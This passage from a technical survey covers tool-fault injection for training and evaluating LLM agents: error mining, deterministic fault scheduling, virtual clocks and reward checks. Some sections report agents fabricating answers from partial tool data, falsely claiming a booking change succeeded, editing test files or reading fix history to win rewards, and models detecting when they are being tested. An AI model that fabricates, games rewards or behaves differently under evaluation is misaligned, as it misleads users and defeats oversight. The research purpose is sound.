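From the chosen family, *J* randomly picks a failure that suits the tool. Dong and colleagues keep a disturbed task only if the agent can still recover and a verifier can confirm the recovery.

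Mining errors on this scale is affordable. At 100 calls a minute, 177,700 calls take about 30 hours. Sorting the errors would use about 12 million tokens at 500 tokens per error, which would cost $24 at an assumed price of $2 per million. Turning the errors into templates takes more care, because the engineer has to replace details of the original request with details of the current one, or a booking tool might return an error about a missing spreadsheet.

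The errors are real, but the injection rule doesn't reproduce how they behave. It draws independently for each return, so an unchanged retry gets through 80% of the time in every error family. This includes permission errors, even though the paper says that repeating the call isn't enough to fix them. The formula also implies that the tool runs before *J* replaces its return. That is realistic for a timeout, but most airlines' systems wouldn't complete a booking and then return "permission denied". An agent that refreshes its credentials and books again, as it should, would end up with two tickets.

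Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, pay more attention to how long faults persist. In their test environment, a retry after a timeout, a network error or a locked database succeeds half the time, while a missing permission or file stays missing. Some of the errors come from the actual component. For example, they deny access to a file by changing its permissions, so the operating system refuses to open it. Combining their persistence rules with mined wording would produce better faults than either method alone. Waiting before a retry still wouldn't help, because the chance of success doesn't depend on time. To make waiting useful, the engineer has to give each temporary fault an end time on the simulated clock.

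### What training on mined errors achieved

Dong and colleagues used the errors in a longer training pipeline. They built 557 coded environments with 60 tasks each, injected the errors and had nine language models attempt the tasks. A model then compared successful attempts with failed ones on the same tasks and wrote 1,170 short recovery rules.

The team then restored environments to the point just before an attempt's first mistake. They showed the relevant rule to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and let it continue. If the verifier accepted the outcome, they kept the new steps and deleted the rule from the prompt. In other examples, the task restarted from the beginning or a simulated user pointed out the mistake. Together with the model's ordinary successes, these examples made up 54,000 trajectories for it to imitate.

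The next stage was reinforcement learning on 2,500 tasks from Song and colleagues' environments. Two of the eight rollouts in each group ran with injected errors. If the 20% rate applied there too, these errors made about 5% of the group's calls fail. An extra training signal favoured tokens that the model rated as more likely when it could see the recovery rule.

The resulting model averaged 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks, compared with 40.2 for the untrained Qwen3-8B and 50.9 for Song and colleagues' model. On AgentNoiseBench, which disturbs tool results and user messages, it scored 29.1, compared with 12.3 and 18.2. NoisyAgent, which its developers trained on the test's own domains, scored 25.9. The scores with disturbed tools show how much of each model's ability survived:

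| Model | Customer service: undisturbed, disturbed | Share kept | Deliveries and travel: undisturbed, disturbed | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2, 14.1 | 54% | 11.4, 3.3 | 29% |
| Song and colleagues | 37.9, 20.8 | 55% | 15.8, 5.0 | 32% |
| Dong and colleagues | 62.1, 38.4 | 62% | 17.5, 9.4 | 54% |

In customer service, most of the improvement is therefore in general skill, and the gain in robustness is modest. The robustness gain looks larger in the other domain, but the scores there are low. Part of every drop in score comes from stricter scoring, because the disturbed tests also require that the agent never went off course in response to the fault.

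Results by failure type give little evidence that the mined errors in particular helped. All eight families are explicit errors, yet on the benchmark's four types of explicit failure, the model had no statistically clear lead over Song and colleagues' model, whose environments inject no outages or timeouts. The model did have a clear lead on misleading and incomplete results, which contain no error message. The recovery examples may therefore have mattered more than the errors' wording.

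The ablations, which remove one component at a time, support the same conclusion. Removing the examples that resume just before a mistake lowered the customer-service average under tool and user noise from 45.9 to 41.3. The average fell to 42.4 without the restarts, 43.0 without the user corrections and 43.7 without the extra training signal. Changing the share of disturbed rollouts made little difference. Dong and colleagues don't report a run with invented errors instead of mined ones, or with errors at their natural frequencies instead of balanced across families, so their results can't show whether realistic errors helped.

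### Balanced families and benchmark errors

Dong and colleagues balance the fault families so that the agent meets rare faults often enough to learn from them. At a 20% injection rate, a network error occurs once in 40 tool calls with balanced families, whereas it would occur about once in 1,700 with natural frequencies.

Balancing the error families distorts the agent's expectations when a message is vague. In the mined data, server failures are more than seven times as common as rate limits, so an agent that reads only "request could not be completed" should suspect a server failure first. Balanced training makes the two equally likely. The harm is probably small, because most errors name their cause, and the four families that a retry might fix make up about half of all errors with or without balancing. An engineer can train on balanced families and still evaluate the agent on the natural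 mix.

The natural mix here comes from benchmarks, and the mix in production may differ. The many authentication errors could reflect test setups without valid credentials, and the gateway errors could come from overloaded test servers. About a fifth of the mined errors concern invalid arguments or missing resources, which a more careful agent would cause less often. Dong and colleagues release counts and families without naming the services, so another team can't look up the wording of a particular airline's refusals. They also note that their families cover only text, and leave latency, concurrency and partial writes to future work.

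For a company that already runs an agent, its own logs are a better source. They record the real wording of errors, when they occurred, how long they lasted, and which calls came before them. The company has to remove personal data first, and the logs cover only the services it already uses.

### Faults without an error message

Copying error messages doesn't help simulate silent faults, which have none. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much the message matters in 1,920 trials of six models on 24 multi-step tasks with executable tools. Each trial had at most one injected fault. The silent fault changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. A language model judged from what the agent wrote next whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

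| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem | Run ended in the fault-free state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A correct result | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| A timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| A missing-tool error | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| A renamed-parameter error | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and against that baseline, the missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery. The wrong values look harmless by this measure because it compares only the environment's state, so it misses cases where an agent reads a wrong value and repeats it to the user.

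Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answers of four agents in 2,100 runs and found fabricated answers, which the state comparison misses. When a tool returned partial data, 38.3% of runs ended with a fabricated answer. In one such run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 from half the rows, when the true figure was $48,750. When the operating system denied access, 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in an honest report of failure.

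In Kraishan's trials, reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear effect on recovery. Kraishan also instructed one pair of models to check every result, which had no measurable effect on how often they noticed problems. Prompting may therefore not be enough, which strengthens the case for including silent faults in training.

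An agent can learn to recognize silent faults too. Kraishan's fault fires once, so if an engineer used it for training, an agent could defeat it by calling every tool twice and comparing the results. Kaynar and colleagues degrade the data again on every repeated call and build another way to complete the task into each environment, which the agent has to find. An implausible value can also give a fault away. A fare that is 60% too high looks suspicious, whereas yesterday's fare looks normal because it was once correct.

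A realistic silent fault may also be impossible for the agent to discover in time. *SSCBench* reports 44 runs in which an agent relied on an injected falsehood and saw evidence against it at some point. In 27 of them, the agent saw that evidence only after it had first used the falsehood. Before training, the engineer should therefore confirm that some permitted sequence of calls exposes each silent fault before the agent has to act on it.

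### Do agents recognise artificial services?

Even when an injected error exactly matches a real one, the service around it is artificial, and capable models sometimes notice. Three separate claims are easy to confuse: that models suspect a simulation, that they behave differently when they do, and that fault training teaches them to spot injected faults.

There is good evidence that some models suspect their tool results are fabricated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, examined the written reasoning of eight recent models in simulated cybersecurity challenges. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of rollouts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and the other models in less than 10%. The researchers caution that such reasoning is hard to verify, and that real cybersecurity exercises can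 contain simulated parts.

A model can also detect that it is being tested without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. In every model, the best classifier scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores show that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models use it.

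In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed each model one transcript from a simulated test and one from a real deployment, and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the models would pick the simulated one half the time.

| Model | Simulated transcript wins | After refinement |
| --- | --- | --- |
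| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

To refine each step, the simulator drafted several versions, and a copy of the tested model criticised them and chose the most convincing. This took roughly as much compute as running the simulator for 235 turns instead of 30. In a separate comparison, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the simulated transcript 66% of the time even before refinement, so a weaker model may not recognise a simulation that a stronger one would.

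A model can recognize a test from the task alone. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, including its tool responses. When Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated real coding tasks, neither refinement nor the use of a real coding program brought Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%, so the environment alone was enough to reveal the test. However, a language model wrote the tool results in these experiments. A coded mock with a database produces fewer contradictions, so the figures don't apply to it directly.

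The evidence that suspicion changes behaviour is weaker. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that expressed awareness of being tested was judged to affect a model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulations of deployment. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their tests more realistic, measured misbehaviour rose in three models and fell in GPT-5.5. Their revisions also changed what the tests asked for, so the shift can't be attributed to suspicion alone. Järviniemi and colleagues consider it possible that GPT-6 Astra acted differently because of its suspicion. None of these studies measured recovery from failed tools, but an agent that believes it isn't booking a real seat might well skip checking for a double booking.

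No published experiment appears to test directly whether fault training teaches agents to spot injected faults. An agent can learn that one particular sentence means "call again" without having any concept of a simulation. Even an agent that knows it is in a sandbox can learn to wait and check, if the sandbox rewards only that behavior.

Two results come close to testing whether injected faults can stand in for real ones. Dong and colleagues' model improved on a benchmark whose faults came from a different injector than the one used in training, so it can't have relied only on memorised sentences, but both sets of faults were artificial. In Kraishan's trials, agents with no fault training treated 91.3% of injected explicit errors as problems, and 90% of the errors that the environments produced by themselves. Whether fault training would widen this small gap is unknown.

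### Testing for recognisable faults

Before training the agent, an engineer can test the injected errors by building a classifier to tell them from real ones. A simple model of word and character patterns trains in minutes on an ordinary processor, so most of the work is collecting real errors. At the error rate in *Agent-Reflex*, collecting 2,000 real errors takes about 14,500 tool returns. Rare error families require far more, about 32,000 returns for 200 rate-limit errors and nearly half a million for 200 network errors.

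The comparison has to match errors by tool and family. Otherwise, the classifier can score well just because injected network errors are 42 times too common. The classifier should also be tested on services that weren't in its training data, since it could score well on familiar ones by memorising their formats. Adding the fault's duration, the number of recent requests and the result of the first retry as inputs lets it detect flaws in behaviour as well as in wording. A score near 0.5 suggests that the injected faults resemble real ones. A high score shows that a usable difference exists, and the features that the classifier relied on show what to fix.

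A strong language model can also compare injected errors with real ones. Comparing 500 pairs at 2,000 tokens each uses a million tokens, which costs a few dollars. For simulator models, *Qwen-AgentWorld* includes a grading prompt that compares simulated responses with real ones on five dimensions and covers error cases.

Held-out templates can show whether the trained agent has learned the wording of the injected errors. An engineer might write 40 wordings of the same rate limit, train on 30 and keep 10 for evaluation, with identical rules for when the limit clears. If the agent recovers less often with the 10 new wordings, it has learned to rely on the ones used in training. Reliably detecting a drop from 60% to 50% takes about 385 rollouts with each set. The total of 770 is well under half of one 2,048-rollout training step. Detecting a five-point drop takes about four times as many rollouts.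 This check can't detect a flaw that all 40 templates share, such as a limit that always clears too soon.

Engineers can partly test whether training on injected faults carries over to real ones by comparing how the agent responds to each. For each error, they record whether the agent repeats the call at once, waits, changes the request, checks the state or gives up. They test the same agent before and after fault training, using the same types of real and injected errors. If training makes the agent wait after injected rate limits but not after real ones, it has learned to recognise the injected errors.

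The real errors have to come from live, read-only tools. If 13.8% of calls fail and about half of those failures are the service's fault, collecting 385 usable errors takes roughly 5,300 calls, or 10,600 for both versions of the agent. That costs about $53 at $5 per 1,000 calls and takes just under two hours at 100 calls a minute. With a commercial service that fails on 1% of calls, the total for both versions would rise to 77,000 calls, $385 and 13 hours. Replaying captured errors word for word costs less, but the engineer again decides how long each fault lasts, so the comparison tests only the effect of the errors' wording.

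## Scheduling faults so that a run can be repeated

An engineer who compares an agent before and after fault training needs both versions to face the same faults. This is hard because the fault plan has to specify which calls fail before anyone knows which calls the agent will make.

### Why one random seed is not enough

The obvious method is to start one random number generator from a fixed seed and draw a number at every tool call. If the number is below 0.05, the call fails. The seed fixes the sequence of numbers, but not which call gets which number. Suppose two rollouts, A and B, share the generator:

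| Number drawn | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.62 | A searches | B searches |
| 0.03 (fault) | B searches | A searches |
| 0.48 | A books | A books |
| 0.91 | B books | B books |

In the second run, B's request arrived a few milliseconds earlier, so the fault hit A instead of B. With 2,048 rollouts in parallel, requests will arrive in a different order every time.

Giving each rollout its own generator fixes this but leaves another problem. A model picks its words partly at random, so its calls vary between runs, and one extra call shifts every later fault. If the agent searches once and then books, the second number (0.03) makes the booking fail. If it searches twice, the same number makes the second search fail instead, and the booking goes through. The seed that ADK attaches to each rule is therefore enough for an evaluation that repeats the same calls in the same order,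 but a training run rarely does that.

### A random number for each call

The injector can instead compute the number from the call with a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.

```python
import hashlib, json

def draw(run_seed, task, plan, tool, args, attempt):
    key = json.dumps([run_seed, task, plan, tool, normalise(args), attempt],
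                     sort_keys=True)
    digest = hashlib.sha256(key.encode()).digest()
    return int.from_bytes(digest[:8], "big") / 2**64  # between 0 and 1

fails = draw(7, "lisbon-berlin", 3, "book", args, attempt=1) < 0.05
```

The order of arrival no longer matters, and an extra search doesn't affect the booking. Computing the hash takes microseconds. Python's built-in `hash` function is unsuitable because by default it gives different results for the same text each time Python starts.

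Changing the run seed changes every fault at once. Including the task prevents two tasks that share a search from always failing together. The plan number lets the engineer choose whether rollouts in a group face the same faults. If four rollouts share plan 3, any difference between their rewards comes from what the agents did. Giving each rollout a different plan adds variety. The arguments need the same normalisation as the lookup keys for recordings, or "LIS" and "Lisbon" will get different faults.

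The attempt number counts how many times the rollout has sent this request. Without it, a retry would produce the same key, number and fault, however long the agent waited. Only a changed request could succeed, and the agent may learn the same thing from replay misses. With the attempt number, each retry gets a new draw and has only a 5% chance of failing again.

An engineer can also leave fields out on purpose to make a fault broader or longer:

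| Fields in the key, besides run seed, task and plan | What fails |
| --- | --- |
| Tool, arguments, attempt number | One request, and a retry draws again |
| Tool, arguments | One request, for the whole rollout |
| Tool | Every call to that tool |
| Service | Every tool that uses that service |
| Position of the call in the rollout | The fifth call, for example, whatever it is |

Scheduling a fault by the call's position puts it at the same depth in every rollout, which is useful for studying timing. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) disturbed agents early, midway or late in a task, and most models did worst when disturbed midway. But the fifth call may be a booking in one rollout and a harmless lookup in another, so the rollouts in a group no longer face the same problem. A retry also moves to the next position, so it usually succeeds even when the fault is meant to persist.

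Identical calls that the agent sends at the same time need a fixed order too. The injector can number them in the order the model wrote them, not the order they arrive. *Distributed Execution Indexing* (2022) addresses the same problem for microservice applications. It gives each call between services an identity that stays the same across runs despite loops and concurrency, so a test can inject the same fault again.

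Hashing also keeps the old faults when the fault rate goes up. If the rate doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, every call with a number below 0.05 still gets a fault, and calls with numbers between 0.05 and 0.10 now get one too. The method doesn't control the agent's choices, so two versions of a model that make different calls will still get different faults.

### How many rollouts stay clean

A small fault rate per call adds up over a long task. If each call fails independently with probability 5%, a rollout of 40 calls has no faults with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A group of eight such rollouts has one fault-free rollout on average, and a third of groups have none.

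| Fault rate per call | Clean after 4 calls | Clean after 14 calls | Clean after 40 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 96% | 87% | 67% |
| 5% | 81% | 49% | 13% |
| 20% | 41% | 4% | 0.01% |

To keep half of the 40-call rollouts free of faults, the engineer would have to lower the fault rate per call to 1.7%. It is simpler to decide first which rollouts are faulty, for example by reserving plan 0 for no faults, and then set the rate for the faulty ones. A rate per call also exposes an agent to more faults the more calls it makes, so checking the itinerary adds a small risk of a fault.

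Random faults seldom produce a particular sequence. Suppose the engineer wants the booking tool to return a 429 error twice and then succeed. At a 5% fault rate, this happens in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.24%, of rollouts, about five in a batch of 2,048. A script that lists the responses in order produces this sequence every time. The engineer can also run a reference solution against the script before training to confirm that the task is still solvable.

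Scripts take time to write, and they cover only failures that someone thought of. An agent can also learn to call three times without waiting. Varying the number of refusals between plans helps, as does including some refusals that never end, but a rate limit should still end at a set time rather than after a set number of calls. The hash can pick a script for each rollout, which combines the variety of random faults with realistic sequences.

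### A clock that the sandbox controls

With a virtual clock, a sandbox can simulate a rate limit or timeout of a set length without a real delay. When the fault plan calls for a 30-second timeout, the sandbox moves the clock forward by 30 seconds and returns the error at once. If each of the 2,048 rollouts in a training step hits two such timeouts, this avoids 34 sandbox-hours of waiting.

The sandbox has to process every event that would have happened during the jump, in order. Suppose a seat hold expires after 20 seconds, and a delayed booking request reaches the airline's database after 25. The booking should fail because the hold is gone. If the sandbox jumps straight to 30 seconds and processes the booking before it clears expired holds, the booking wrongly succeeds. To prevent this, the mock needs a queue of future events, sorted by time.

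Other inconsistencies arise when some parts of the sandbox follow the simulated clock and others follow the machine's:

- If the agent's `sleep` command waits in real time, the simulated rate limit doesn't move. An agent that correctly waits 37 seconds gets refused again and learns that waiting is useless.
- If `date` shows the machine's time, it gives the instant timeout away. Software can intercept most requests for the time, but some programs bypass it.
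- If the mock issues login tokens by simulated time and a library checks them by machine time, the library may accept an expired token or reject a new one as coming from the future.

Each rollout needs its own clock, or a timeout in one would expire seat holds in another. Two simultaneous 30-second timeouts should take 30 seconds in total, not 60.

The engineer also has to decide how much simulated time passes while the model generates tokens. Real generation time depends on how busy the servers are, so using it could make a hold expire in one run and not in the next. Advancing the simulated clock by a fixed amount per token, such as 20 milliseconds, keeps the run repeatable.

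### Disturbances written by a language model

The hash determines when a fault occurs, but the fault's content still has to be written. In AgentNoiseBench, a language model writes it. Wang and colleagues took the types of disturbance from logs of real conversations between users and agents. They then refined the language model's prompt to lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while leaving each task solvable. They froze this prompt and used it to test 24 models in customer service, deliveries and travel, and question answering.

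In AgentNoiseBench, accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Disturbed tool results lowered accuracy more than disturbed user messages, and outright tool failures lowered it most. This seems to contradict Mazumder and Lia, whose agents handled explicit errors well and silent ones badly. The results probably differ because Mazumder and Lia gave credit for noticing a problem and reporting it honestly, whereas AgentNoiseBench requires the agent to finish the task. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may lose less accuracy.

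Disturbances can differ even when the prompt is frozen, because each agent makes different calls and the language model can word its output differently each time. To repeat a run exactly, the engineer has to save each disturbed response under its fault key and reuse it.

### How NoisyAgent raises the difficulty

*Learning to Act under Noise*, by Chen and colleagues, presents NoisyAgent, a training method that uses similar disturbances. Several of NoisyAgent's developers also worked on AgentNoiseBench. Before a rollout starts, an injector can make the simulated user ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded without changing the user's goal. During the rollout, it can replace tool results with failures or make them incomplete, misleading or cluttered. The injector, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is nine times the size of the smaller agent that Chen and colleagues trained.

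Training starts without disturbances. For each type of disturbance, the trainer compares the success rates of clean and disturbed rollouts of the same tasks:

$$\Delta = \text{success rate}_{\text{clean}} - \text{success rate}_{\text{disturbed}}$$

When Δ falls below 0.05, the trainer makes the disturbances more frequent or severe and applies them to more rollouts, up to half of each group.

This schedule is hard to repeat because it depends on measured success. With 32 tasks and 64 rollouts of each, half of them disturbed, each success rate comes from 1,024 rollouts, and chance moves Δ by up to about two percentage points. The paper's appendix instead lists 16 tasks with 32 rollouts each, so each rate would come from 256 rollouts and chance could move Δ by about four points, almost as much as the threshold. A second run with the same seed could therefore raise the difficulty at different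 steps. To repeat the run, the engineer has to log the difficulty at every step and use the logged values in the second run.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. They compared NoisyAgent with GSPO, a variant of GRPO, which used the same tasks without disturbances. The averages over the six domains are:

| | 8B, disturbed | 8B, clean | 32B, disturbed | 32B, clean |
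| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 14.9 | 19.3 | 21.5 | 28.7 |
| GSPO without disturbances | 22.1 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 35.9 |
| NoisyAgent | 25.9 | 29.9 | 32.1 | 37.7 |

Ordinary training with GSPO made the agents better at the tasks but no more robust. The 8B model kept 77% of its clean score under disturbance both before and after GSPO, compared with 86% after NoisyAgent. The 32B model kept 75% before training, 76% after GSPO and 85% after NoisyAgent. Agents trained with NoisyAgent also scored slightly higher on clean tasks in every domain.

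These results are little evidence of how the agents would handle unfamiliar tools or faults, because the agents trained on the test's own domains, with nearly the same kinds of disturbance. When Dong and colleagues reproduced the method for the 8B model, the trained model scored 42.8 on clean τ²-Bench tasks, up from 26.2 for the untrained model. On BFCL, it scored 35.6, below the untrained model's 40.4. The reproduction may differ from the original, but the drop suggests that the gains don't carry over to every benchmark.

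### What the ablations support

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 8B model and the delivery tasks.

| Training | Disturbed | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full NoisyAgent | 21.5 | 22.3 |
| Fixed difficulty | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| No disturbances | 16.0 | 21.3 |
| Disturbances in every rollout | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| No training | 11.8 | 13.8 |

Keeping some rollouts free of disturbances mattered most. When every rollout had disturbances, the trained agent barely outperformed the untrained model, even on disturbed tasks. A 5% fault rate per call is close to that setting when a rollout has 40 calls, because only 13% of rollouts have no faults.

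Disturbances of fixed difficulty added 4 points on disturbed tasks. The adaptive schedule raised the gain to 5.5, and the extra 1.5 points could be chance. Fixed difficulty is also much easier to repeat, so it is the better starting point. Checking this on other tasks would take a lot of compute. A run of 100 steps takes three to five days, which is 2,300 to 3,800 GPU-hours on the 32 GPUs that Chen and colleagues used for the 8B model.

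On disturbed retail tasks, the trained agent made 11.4 tool calls on average, compared with 13.9 for the untrained model, but wrote about twice as much text. Chen and colleagues interpret the lower number of calls as a drop in redundant ones. They also examined 23 retail tasks that only the trained agent completed. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered all the information it needed but never carried out the final action. In one example, a user confirmed the return of a keyboard and a mouse, and the untrained model started recommending desk lamps instead of processing the return.

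### Comparing clean and faulty rollouts

When a group contains both clean and faulty rollouts, the trainer has to decide which rewards to compare. NoisyAgent computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each kind, while Dong and colleagues pool the whole group. Suppose four clean rollouts earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, and four faulty ones earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The pooled mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If the two kinds are kept separate, the mean is 0.75 for the clean rollouts and 0.25 for the faulty ones, and both standard deviations are 0.43.

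| Rollout | Pooled advantage | Separate advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, succeeds | +1 | +0.58 |
| Clean, fails | −1 | −1.73 |
| Faulty, succeeds | +1 | +1.73 |
| Faulty, fails | −1 | −0.58 |

Separate normalisation gives a success despite faults three times the weight of an ordinary success, and it penalises a failure less if the rollout was faulty. This suits fault training, because recovering from a lost booking response is harder than booking when no response is lost. Pooling gives both kinds of success the same weight. It also gives the faulty rollouts a total advantage of −2 and the clean ones +2, so the update discourages much of what the agent did after a fault.

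*Stratified GRPO* (2025) calls the error from comparing unlike trajectories "cross-stratum bias" and also removes it by normalising within each kind. It studies search agents whose trajectories differ in structure, not agents that face faults. With faults, pooling mostly adds noise and causes little lasting bias, as long as the fault plan alone determines which rollouts are faulty. Pooling then lowers the advantage of every possible response to a 429 error by the same amount, which favours none of them, so the effect largely cancels out over many updates.

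Normalising disturbed and undisturbed rollouts separately requires enough of each. Dong and colleagues disturb only two of the eight rollouts in each group. If those two were compared only with each other, they would contribute nothing whenever their rewards matched, which happens 62.5% of the time at a 25% success rate. At that rate, the 32 disturbed rollouts in NoisyAgent's larger setting would almost never all have the same reward. Dong and colleagues pool the two kinds for a related reason, to keep failures in the training data without letting them form a contrast of their own. Neither team reports a run that changes only the normalisation, so which method works better is still unknown.

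If the trainer normalises faulty and fault-free rollouts separately, it should group them by the plan it assigned, not by whether a fault occurred. A rollout with a faulty plan should stay in the faulty group even if it meets no fault. Under a random rate per call, an agent that makes more calls is more likely to meet a fault, so grouping by what occurred would sort rollouts partly by the agent's behaviour. A careful agent that checks the itinerary would end up in the faulty group more often.

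## Checking that the reward still measures the agent

Comparing clean and faulty rollouts fairly doesn't help if the rewards are wrong. An injected fault can make a task impossible, so that even perfect behaviour scores zero. The training infrastructure can also fail by accident, and the trainer may then count the failure as the agent's mistake.

### One lost success in a group of eight

Suppose four of eight booking attempts succeed, but the machine hosting one of the successful rollouts restarts before the verifier reads the database. The verifier finds no reservation and returns 0. Under the GRPO formula, this changes every advantage in the group:

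| Rollout | Correct rewards | Crash scored as 0 | Crashed rollout left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The success that crashed | +1 | −0.77 | None |
| Each of the other three successes | +1 | +1.29 | +1.15 |
| Each of the four failures | −1 | −0.77 | −0.87 |

The agent booked the right flight in the crashed rollout, but the update discourages everything it did there. The real failures get a smaller penalty than they should, and the other successes get a larger boost than they should. Excluding the crashed rollout from the calculation brings these penalties and boosts closer to their correct values, but loses one good example.

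The damage is worse when the agent is good at the task. If all eight attempts succeed, the group should contribute nothing to the update. But if one crashes and is scored as zero, the other seven get +0.38 each and the crashed one gets −2.65.

Even a low error rate affects many groups. Wang and colleagues' generated environments suggest a rate of 4%. If rollouts fail independently at that rate, nearly half of all 16-rollout groups contain at least one failure.

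### Testing each task under each fault plan

An engineer can find impossible tasks before training by running a known correct solution under every fault plan. The solution needs a scripted policy for handling faults, because a fixed list of calls would stop at the first error.

| What the script receives | What it does next |
| --- | --- |
| A 429 with a Retry-After header | Waits for the stated time on the simulated clock, then resends |
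| A timeout on a search | Resends |
| A timeout on a booking | Lets pending requests finish, fetches the itinerary and resends only if it is empty |
| Repeated errors from one tool | Switches to an equivalent tool |
| Repeated errors from every suitable tool | Stops and reports the problem |

The script may use only information that the agent would see. If it could read the fault plan, it might complete tasks that no agent could. It also has to obey the agent's limits on calls and time. For example, a 13-call solution that needs three retries is impossible under a 15-call limit.

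The engineer also runs an empty solution, which does nothing and should fail:

```python
def check(task, plan):
    for _ in range(2):
        if run(task, plan, task.reference, policy=scripted) != 1:
            return "reference solution fails"
        if run(task, plan, solution=[], policy=None) != 0:
            return "empty solution passes"
    return "keep"
```

Testing the verifier with an empty solution, one that does nothing, matters most when the fault plan is designed to make the task impossible. If the only booking tool stays down, the agent should stop and tell the user, but the ordinary verifier scores that response zero. A verifier that only checks for an unchanged database would reward an agent that did nothing. It should therefore also check that the agent tried to book and reported the failure in its final message.

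For after-write timeouts, a third script that retries blindly should fail. If it passes, the verifier isn't detecting duplicate bookings.

When a check fails, the engineer can often drop that combination of task and plan but keep the task for other plans. This requires a fixed set of plans, because nobody can check a plan the injector invents during training. Even then, the check covers only the calls the script makes. An agent that words its search differently may meet a different fault, so permanent faults should come from deliberately written plans rather than from random draws.

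### What preflight checks have caught

Yan and colleagues run a similar check, without injected faults, on the programming tasks that use their Sandman service. Each task's reference patch, a code change known to solve it, has to pass twice, and an empty patch has to fail twice. This takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task. At that rate, checking 1,000 tasks under ten fault plans each would take 600 to 1,400 sandbox-hours, or roughly $60 to $280 at the list prices they cite. A booking task, whose verifier only reads a small database, should cost less to check.

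To see how much verdicts depend on the sandbox, Yan and colleagues graded the 500 reference patches of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, under different combinations of eight settings, including processor limits, memory, network access and time zone. Verdicts changed for 15 patches, 11 because outbound traffic was blocked and four because of processor limits. Two more patches failed consistently, and two gave unstable results. In a second collection of 2,401 tasks, the verdicts on 115 (4.8%) depended on sandbox conditions.

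A fault that cuts the network or limits processor time can change verdicts in the same way if it is still active during grading. The engineer should switch off the injector before the verifier runs, or grade in a separate sandbox. The verifier should also read the mock's database directly, because a query through the proxy could receive an injected error.

The empty patch passed on two of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. An earlier training campaign had included both, and stricter tests showed that 19% to 23% of the solutions it rewarded on them were wrong. These wrong solutions accounted for less than 0.4% of all the campaign's rewards.

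Other collections have similar defects. In *LEGO-RL*, a framework for training coding agents, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected had a verifier that wrongly applied the reference patch itself. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. An engineer should first run the check without injecting faults, or it will be unclear whether a failure comes from the plan or the task.

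Checking the grader with stored solutions doesn't test how it collects an agent's work. In a short training run by Yan and colleagues, the agent's patch failed to apply at first in 165 of 640 gradings, because the extracted patch included edits that were already in the sandbox image. Their grader undid those edits and tried again. Without that step, about a quarter of the rollouts would have scored zero whatever the agent had done.

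The agent can corrupt the reward too. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues found that agents read the project's version history, which can contain the fix, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%, and edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%. In the booking task, an agent with a terminal could write a reservation straight into the mock's database or read the fault plan. The engineer should keep the database and the fault plan where the agent can't reach them.

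### Whether the agent could have discovered a silent fault

A scripted policy that reacts to errors can't test silent faults, because they return no errors. For these faults, the engineer has to show that the agent could find contradicting evidence in time.

In an example from *SSCBench*, a user asks an agent to change a flight reservation. The tool reports success, but the injected fault has prevented the change. In one run, the agent tells the user that the flight has changed, then reads the reservation and finds it unchanged. In another, it reads the unchanged reservation first and still makes the same false claim. The fault and the outcome are identical, but only the second agent ignored evidence it had already seen.

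If the verifier checks only the reservation, both runs get zero. That is fair only if the agent could have read the true reservation before making the claim.

*SSCBench* turns this into a condition for admitting a fault. Let *T*ₑ be the step at which the agent has seen enough to refute the false information, and *T*ₛ the step at which it first uses the affected fact. The fault is admissible if some permitted sequence of calls gives

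$$T_E < T_S$$

The calls may use only information the agent could have at that point. The evidence must also concern the same record as the false response, come from a source at least as authoritative, and be unaffected by the fault. For example, when the benchmark replaces an option on an ordered item, the agent can use the product catalogue to refute the change only once it can tell which entry belongs to that item.

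An engineer can write one such sequence for each silent fault and run it before training. Meeting the condition shows only that an agent could have discovered the fault. In the benchmark's 1,191 faulted runs, the calls an agent made determined whether it saw the evidence in time.

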